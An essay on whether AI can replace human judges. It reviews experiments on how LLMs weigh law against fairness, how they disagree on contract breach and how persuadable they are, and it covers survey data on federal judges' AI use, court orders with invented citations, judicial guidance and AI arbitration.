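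In close calls, Posner wants "a human to flip the coin", so that people can argue about the result. If a case is a coin flip, a human is no more likely than a machine to get it right, so his reason must be that people can hold a human to account and dispute the choice. David Lat, a legal commentator, would accept more automation in low-stakes cases. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, he says he would have let a "judge-bot" decide his own traffic ticket, and he suggests trying one in minor cases where all parties consent and may appeal to a human.

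### When law and fairness conflict

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, studied cases in which the rule and the circumstances favor different outcomes. Their six experiments covered about 50,000 decisions by three LLMs (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), laypeople, and legal professionals, including judges. These cases have no demonstrably correct answer, so they match Roberts's gray areas more closely than the accident case does.

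The human participants balanced law and justice, but the LLMs mostly did not. When Katz and Zamir told the LLMs to follow the law, they largely ignored justice, both in their decisions and in the reasons they gave. When told to decide according to justice, they disregarded the legal rules. Supplying precedents or requiring reasons affected people but made little difference to the LLMs. The LLMs became somewhat less rigid when told to consider sympathy for the litigants, or when asked to predict what a judge would decide instead of deciding themselves, but they remained far more rigid than people.

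This is the best experimental support for Roberts's premise about gray areas, because combining a rule with the facts that make it harsh is a large part of what people mean by judgment. Newer models have overtaken all the ones tested, but progress alone may not change the finding. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were more strictly formalist in the accident case than some of the other LLMs. Developers have also had little reason to train a model to depart from the law when it is unfair, and many users would object if they did.

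Katz and Zamir also found that LLMs' decisions varied much less than people's. This is compatible with the instability that Grimmelmann and his co-authors reported, because a model can give nearly the same answer every time it receives the same question and a different one after a small change in the wording. A model might therefore treat two defendants with identical cases differently because their lawyers phrased the facts differently.

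Consistency also has a drawback in gray areas. Human judges with different philosophies disagree, which exposes weak reasoning and gives higher courts competing answers to choose from. If every court used the same model, one contestable view could determine the outcome of every similar case in the country.

### The choice of model

A court that wanted to use an LLM would have to choose one, and the models disagree. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner describes a study he co-wrote with Matthew Krzus, which the legal technology company Filevine issued as a working paper. It covers 158,388 decisions by five LLMs on whether someone should break a contract to take a more profitable offer when damages would fully compensate the other side. Legal thinkers have long disagreed about this. Some follow Oliver Wendell Holmes, who held that a contract leaves a party free to perform or pay damages,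 and others regard a contract as a promise that one ought to keep.

In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, Gemini Pro in 71.3% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.1 in 3.9%. Rizner suggests that the difference may come from the values developers built into the models. All of them correctly calculated the point at which a breach would become profitable, so arithmetic does not explain it.

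The models still disagreed when told to act as the client's attorney. The instruction raised Claude Opus 4.1's rate of recommending breach by 24.4 percentage points, lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 21.0, and left GPT-5's at 100%. The models were giving advice, not deciding a lawsuit, and a court would usually award damages whatever it thought of the morality of the breach. Still, the results show how the choice of model can settle a disputed question of values before anyone reads the facts of a case.

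Coan and Surden (2024) argue in *The Law of Conservation of Judgment* that using AI to interpret the Constitution or decide other legal questions moves value judgments to another stage rather than removing the need for them. Katz and Zamir's LLMs decided by law or by justice depending on their instructions, so whoever wrote the instructions made the most important choice. In Rizner's study, much of the result depended on which model the user picked. People would therefore still make the judgments Roberts has in mind, but those people might be software developers or court administrators, and the public might never learn what they chose.

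### How far advocates sway the machine

A judge has to listen to both sides and be open to persuasion, but a side should not win merely because it has the better lawyer. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, measured how LLMs handle this balance on hard questions. They used 15 appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Each had a dissent, which showed that competent experts had reached different answers.

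Four LLMs of differing skill acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments between them. Suttle and Lillis then gave 20 LLM judges (some of them the same model with different settings) the facts and one argument for each side, always from two different advocates. Because they assigned advocates to sides at random, a judge that ignored the quality of the arguments should have favored each advocate half the time. For a pair of advocates with *m*₁ and *m*₂ wins in *n* trials, they defined persuadability as

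|*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, the score is 0.25, the difference between the advocate's 75% success rate and 50%. The highest possible score is 0.5.

Every LLM judge could be persuaded to some extent. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won from 63% to over 90% of the time. With the large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as judges, it won roughly 66% to 79% of the time.

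A judge with a low score may have resisted a clever argument because it analyzed the case well, or because it cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one and decides on something irrelevant, such as which side came first. Suttle and Lillis found evidence of the second explanation in at least some models. They also noticed that a judge occasionally named a winner that its preceding reasoning did not support, the fault Posner put first on his list.

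The experiment shows that an LLM's answer in real gray areas can depend heavily on who wrote the argument. It does not show that human judges do better, because no human judges decided the same 15 cases on the same arguments. Clients pay more for good lawyers because they assume that human judges can be persuaded too.

### New law from existing information

Roberts's remaining premise is that AI relies largely on existing information, which can inform but not make decisions about how the law should develop. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) gives a philosophical version of this premise. He argues that even if an AI system accurately predicted how a good judge would decide, its answer would come from correlations in past legal texts, such as patterns of syntax. He considers an AI judge of this kind undesirable however good the technology becomes.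 Volokh would disagree because he evaluates the result rather than the process.

AI systems that learn from old material can still reach new conclusions, so Roberts was wrong if he meant that they can only repeat what they have read. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson recounted that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

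Mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof, and a computer can check each step, but no similar check exists for a court deciding whether to recognize a new kind of injury. Compensating more victims may raise costs for everyone else, and a judge who favors either compensation or lower costs has not made an error that a program could find. Past cases contain good arguments for both. An LLM could write either opinion, perhaps better than most judges, and could propose a compromise that nobody had considered. It would still have to rank the interests at stake, and that ranking would have to come from its training, its instructions or the person using it.

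That does not quite establish the need for human judges. Volokh's article discusses choosing AI judges for their ideology or judicial philosophy, much as presidents and senators choose human ones now. Under that system, elected officials would select the values and a machine would apply them to each new question. Roberts would also need to argue that the person who chooses the values should hear the case.

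## Has AI changed the work of trial judges?

Human judges still decide cases in American courts nearly three years after Roberts predicted that they would be around for a while. *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026) reported that neither courts nor the companies selling to them had suggested replacing judges with AI. But three years is a short time to test a prediction about officials who serve for life. Roberts also predicted, more specifically, that AI would significantly affect judicial work, especially in trial courts. The evidence for that is mixed.

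### How many federal judges use AI

The best figures come from a December 2025 survey by Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. They identified 1,738 active federal judges below the Supreme Court and picked 502 at random, about 29% of each type. They asked how often these judges used any of twelve AI tools, including ChatGPT and the AI research features of the legal database Westlaw. Of the 112 who replied, 61.6% had used at least one in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily.

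Nearly all the replies came from trial-level judges. District judges preside over federal trials and sentence defendants, magistrate judges handle many hearings and preliminary matters for them, and bankruptcy judges decide bankruptcy cases.

| Type of judge | Asked | Replied | Use AI weekly or daily | Never use it | Permit it in chambers | Formally prohibit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 92 | 31 | 32.2% | 35.5% | 30.0% | 6.7% |
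| Magistrate | 177 | 32 | 21.9% | 37.5% | 40.0% | 26.7% |
| District | 182 | 43 | 13.9% | 46.5% | 33.4% | 26.2% |

District judges, who hear the allocutions Roberts wrote about, used AI least. But so few judges replied that each group's figures have a margin of error of up to about 14 to 17 percentage points, so the ranking could be due to who happened to answer.

Only six appellate judges replied. The published percentages imply that all six had used at least one of the tools, two of them weekly, while about 59% of the 106 trial-level judges had used at least one. These figures don't support Roberts's view that AI would affect trial courts most, but six volunteers are far too few to count against it.

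The overall figure of 61.6% may also overstate how much judges rely on AI. When asked later what they used it for, 51% said they did not use AI in their work, including fifteen judges who had just reported using a tool.

Legal research was the most common use, at 30%, followed by reviewing documents, at 15.5%. Two judges said they used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions. Two said they used it to "make decisions" and five to "inform decisions", but the questionnaire did not define either phrase.

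A third of the judges let the people in their chambers use AI, 20.4% formally prohibited it, 17.6% discouraged it and 24.1% had no official policy. These policies overlap in practice. One judge who encouraged AI firmly barred it from generating the content of orders, and one who formally prohibited it let law clerks use Westlaw's AI for research. Some judges did not know whether their clerks used it.

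### From chronologies to drafts

Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in San Antonio who co-wrote the survey, says he gives the filings to an AI tool before a hearing, and it produces a timeline of the case and the parties' claims. He told Wu that a law clerk would spend 30 minutes to an hour on the same timeline. He may also ask the tool to suggest questions for a lawyer or find weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument. In areas of law he knows well, he sometimes has AI draft the ruling after he has decided.

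Rodriguez started drafting this way only recently. In *Judging AI* (2025), he wrote that he did not use generative AI to draft orders filed in a case. The article describes his experiments after a trial over Texas election law, which involved about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. After publishing his ruling on the free-speech claims, he had a tool running Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a decision on one of them, a challenge to restrictions on paid canvassing in the presence of mail-in ballots.

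Only two or three of the dozen pages the tool produced were relevant. It applied the same demanding constitutional test that Rodriguez had applied, but he suspected it did so because the plaintiffs, who favored that test, had filed more briefs. On his second attempt, he gave detailed instructions and asked only for findings of fact, and the results impressed him. However, he had told the tool to provide conclusions "showing how" the law had limited the plaintiffs' speech, and he had not asked for evidence that the law did little harm. This did not matter because he had already ruled, but a judge who gave the same instructions before ruling would receive a well-cited argument for one side.

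Rodriguez warns that judges may become anchored to an AI answer, or accept it because it matches what they already believe. A judge who decides before asking for a draft reduces the risk of anchoring. But judges have long said that some opinions "won't write", meaning that trying to justify the decision reveals that it is wrong. A tool that can write a fluent justification for either result weakens that test.

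AI can influence a decision well before drafting begins. Rodriguez told Wu how he would start reviewing a request to resolve an age discrimination case without a trial. He would upload all the evidence and ask the tool to identify statements that appear discriminatory. If it missed an important remark and the plaintiff's lawyer did not stress it, he might end the case without knowing about the remark. A law clerk could miss it too, so judging the tool requires comparing its error rate with a clerk's.

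Christopher Patterson, chief judge of a Florida trial court, uses AI to analyze the law in the parties' filings and assess whether a claim has legal support. That assessment is a legal conclusion, although Patterson tells his judges not to let the tool replace their own judgment. Anthony Porcelli, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, used AI during a hearing to research a question that had just arisen, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026). A judge who does this has little time to check the answer, but if the judge reads it aloud, the lawyers can dispute it at once, which they cannot do when a judge consults research privately.

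eDiscovery Today's *David Horrigan Highlights the Erroneous* (2026) quotes a footnote in which the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court above Rodriguez's, warned against a public perception that federal judges "outsource our judgment to AI tools". The company JetStream Security objects that the footnote misrepresents a newspaper article about Rodriguez. The article reported that he and his clerks spent ten months on the election ruling before he ran the evidence through an AI tool out of curiosity.

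### The meaning of "landscaping"

Appellate judges have used AI too. ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* describes how appellate judge Schlegel uses it to search long case records and summarize testimony, as a trial judge might. Judge Kevin Newsom asked it about a question of law.

The Eleventh Circuit (2024), another federal appeals court, ruled on an insurance dispute that May, and Newsom wrote a separate opinion about consulting ChatGPT. James Snell had installed an in-ground trampoline with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden cap. He and his insurer disagreed about whether this was "landscaping", a word his policy used but did not define.

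Newsom began with dictionaries, but they left him unsure whether landscaping had to involve natural features or serve an aesthetic purpose. Photographs of the project made him feel that it was not landscaping, but he could not say why, and he distrusted deciding by instinct. One of his clerks asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", and then whether installing an in-ground trampoline qualified. ChatGPT answered that it could, contrary to Newsom's first impression, while Google's Bard gave a less definite answer.

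The court rejected Snell's claim for another reason. In his insurance application he had denied doing any work on recreational or playground equipment, and Alabama law treats the application as part of the policy. ChatGPT therefore did not affect the result. But if the case had depended on the word, Newsom's second query would have been nearly the same question the court had to answer. He acknowledged that asking it might have been a mistake.

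Newsom proposes using LLMs as one aid alongside dictionaries, because the models learn from the way ordinary people write. He published his queries and the answers so readers can examine them. But Grimmelmann and his co-authors found that the answers were unstable when they reworded such questions, and disclosure does not solve that problem. Newsom himself noticed a related weakness. When asked for the ordinary meaning of "toboggan", ChatGPT described only a sled, although in parts of the United States the word also means a stocking cap.

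His experiment is a reason to doubt that AI matters mainly in trial courts. Trial judges can hand over more work because they have more evidence to summarize and more routine orders to draft. But appellate judges spend most of their time on questions of law, and an AI that answers a legal question is closer to deciding the case than one that puts events in order.

### Errors in judicial orders

In October 2025, two federal trial judges acknowledged that their staff had used AI in preparing faulty orders. Neals (2025), a judge in New Jersey, wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT without permission to research an opinion in a securities case. The opinion contained nonexistent case quotations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Admit AI Use After Rulings Are Flagged* (2025). Wingate (2025), a judge in Mississippi, wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to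 help draft a temporary restraining order. The order paused a state law against diversity programs in public schools, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*.

Both judges said an early draft had reached the public docket without their usual review. Wingate replaced his order within three days. Neals removed his opinion about three weeks after issuing it, when a defense lawyer pointed out the errors.

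The judges responded differently. Neals turned his unwritten ban on generative AI for research and drafting into a written policy, which dismayed proponents of the technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft before it reaches him, and his staff attach printed copies of the cited cases to the final version.

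In his reply to Roberts, Butterick predicted that within three years a published decision would include an AI-invented citation that had slipped past every level of human verification. Wu reports that the two judges' filings included citations to nonexistent cases, so the main part of the forecast came true in about a year and a half. The part about verification is debatable, because the judges said the drafts had not gone through the checks.

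A Georgia divorce case, *Shahid v. Esaam*, fits the forecast better. In June 2025 the state's Court of Appeals threw out a trial judge's order that relied on nonexistent cases. The court suspected that AI had invented them. Apparently, one side's lawyer had drafted the order and the judge had signed it.

Butterick's greater fear was that later courts would trust such a citation and turn an invented rule into a real one. Someone objected in time in these three cases, but courts cannot count on that, particularly when the other side has no lawyer. One judge in the survey, whose caseload has ranged from 3,500 to 5,500 cases, expected to miss invented cases in lawyers' briefs unless the opposing lawyer noticed them.

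### A flood of filings

Butterick also warned that AI-assisted filings would flood the courts with a mixture of truths, half-truths and falsehoods. Several judges in the survey described something similar. One, who was otherwise optimistic about AI, wrote that people without lawyers now regularly use it to produce long filings that look sophisticated but are often frivolous, and that this multiplies the work in those cases.

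The size of the increase is unclear. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told the Senate that it did not systematically track the action judges take over AI in filings. InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), which relays a Reuters story, reports that people without lawyers filed 49% of appeals in the Ninth Circuit in the previous year. Many such people could turn to AI for help, but the figure does not measure how many have.

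Courts have started using AI to handle the filings they receive. The Ninth Circuit uses it to convert handwritten filings into readable text. The Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits also use it to check tens of thousands of documents against their filing rules, as Butterick had recommended in his reply to Roberts. All three are appellate courts, and the work is clerical.

Roberts also expected a change in how judges understand AI's role in the cases before them. *Visible to the Court* (2026) identified 559 federal court opinions from 2006 to April 2026 in which AI was central to the dispute. Judges are thus having to deal with AI as a subject of litigation, whether or not they use it themselves.

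### Guidance, rules and pilots

In July 2025 the federal judiciary sent its judges and staff interim guidance, which it did not publish. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, the guidance cautions against delegating core judicial functions, including deciding cases, to AI and recommends extreme caution on novel legal questions. It also advises users to verify everything AI produces and consider whether to disclose its use. This is close to Roberts's view that AI may inform decisions but not make them. The guidance consists of recommendations and does not define when a summary or a suggested question becomes part of the decision.

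Judge Sidney Thomas leads the task force that wrote the guidance. InternetUA reported in September 2026 that the 24-member task force had identified more than 60 issues and prepared 30 recommendations, with further work expected within a year.

In August 2025, the judiciary published a proposed evidence rule, Rule 707, for machine-generated opinions that a party offers without an expert witness. By November 2026, Law360 was reporting that the judiciary's rulemaking on AI had stalled because of the burden on litigators, the slow pace of policymaking and the difficulty of defining AI.

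Some courts have started using AI without waiting for rules. In March 2026, Los Angeles County Superior Court announced a year-long pilot with Learned Hand, which makes an AI tool for judges. The court is limiting the tool to certain civil motions for now. Samantha Jessner, one of the judges testing it, uses it to find the controlling authorities on a subject and to help draft rulings. The company told Wu that trial courts in ten states and the Michigan Supreme Court also use its tool.

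Training has lagged behind judges' use of AI. In the Northwestern survey, 45.5% of judges said their court administration had provided no AI training. *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (Sawicki, 2026) described both training and regulation as "scattershot". *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) proposes a secure environment, controlled by the judiciary, where judges could test the most advanced models. Such tests would be more informative if they measured how often judges changed their decisions after seeing the AI's answer, as well as how much time the tool saved.

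### Where a machine decides first

In the United States, the clearest example of AI making the initial decision in a dispute is in private arbitration. The American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit that administers disputes outside the courts, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025. The system was first offered for construction disputes decided on documents alone, and both sides must agree to use it. It analyzes the claims and evidence and drafts a reasoned award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary and signs.

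This arrangement avoids most of Roberts's objections. Nobody testifies, so there is no demeanor to read, and an award between two companies does not set a precedent for anyone else. A human has the final say, unlike in baseball's new system, but the arbitrator begins with a draft answer. How much the arbitrator's review matters depends on how often arbitrators change the draft and whether they study the documents before reading it. The experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that even a brief review may satisfy the public. Courts rarely overturn arbitration awards for mistakes of law or fact, so an error the arbitrator misses will probably stand.

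Brazil and China have taken AI further into public courts while keeping human judges formally in charge. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court introduced a generative AI system called MARIA in December 2024 to help draft case reports and summaries, and the National Council of Justice requires human supervision of such tools. China's Supreme People's Court declared in 2022 that AI may assist judges but must not decide in their place. A court in Shenzhen has used an LLM since 2024 to help judges review cases and draft judgments. Both countries have enormous caseloads, which give their judges a strong reason to accept a usable draft.

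The survival of the office of judge is a poor measure of how much judges still decide. The Constitution protects federal judges' posts, but it doesn't stop two companies from agreeing to have a machine draft the decision in a construction dispute. If many others did the same, Roberts's prediction that human judges will be "around for a while" would still hold, but they would have fewer disputes to decide.
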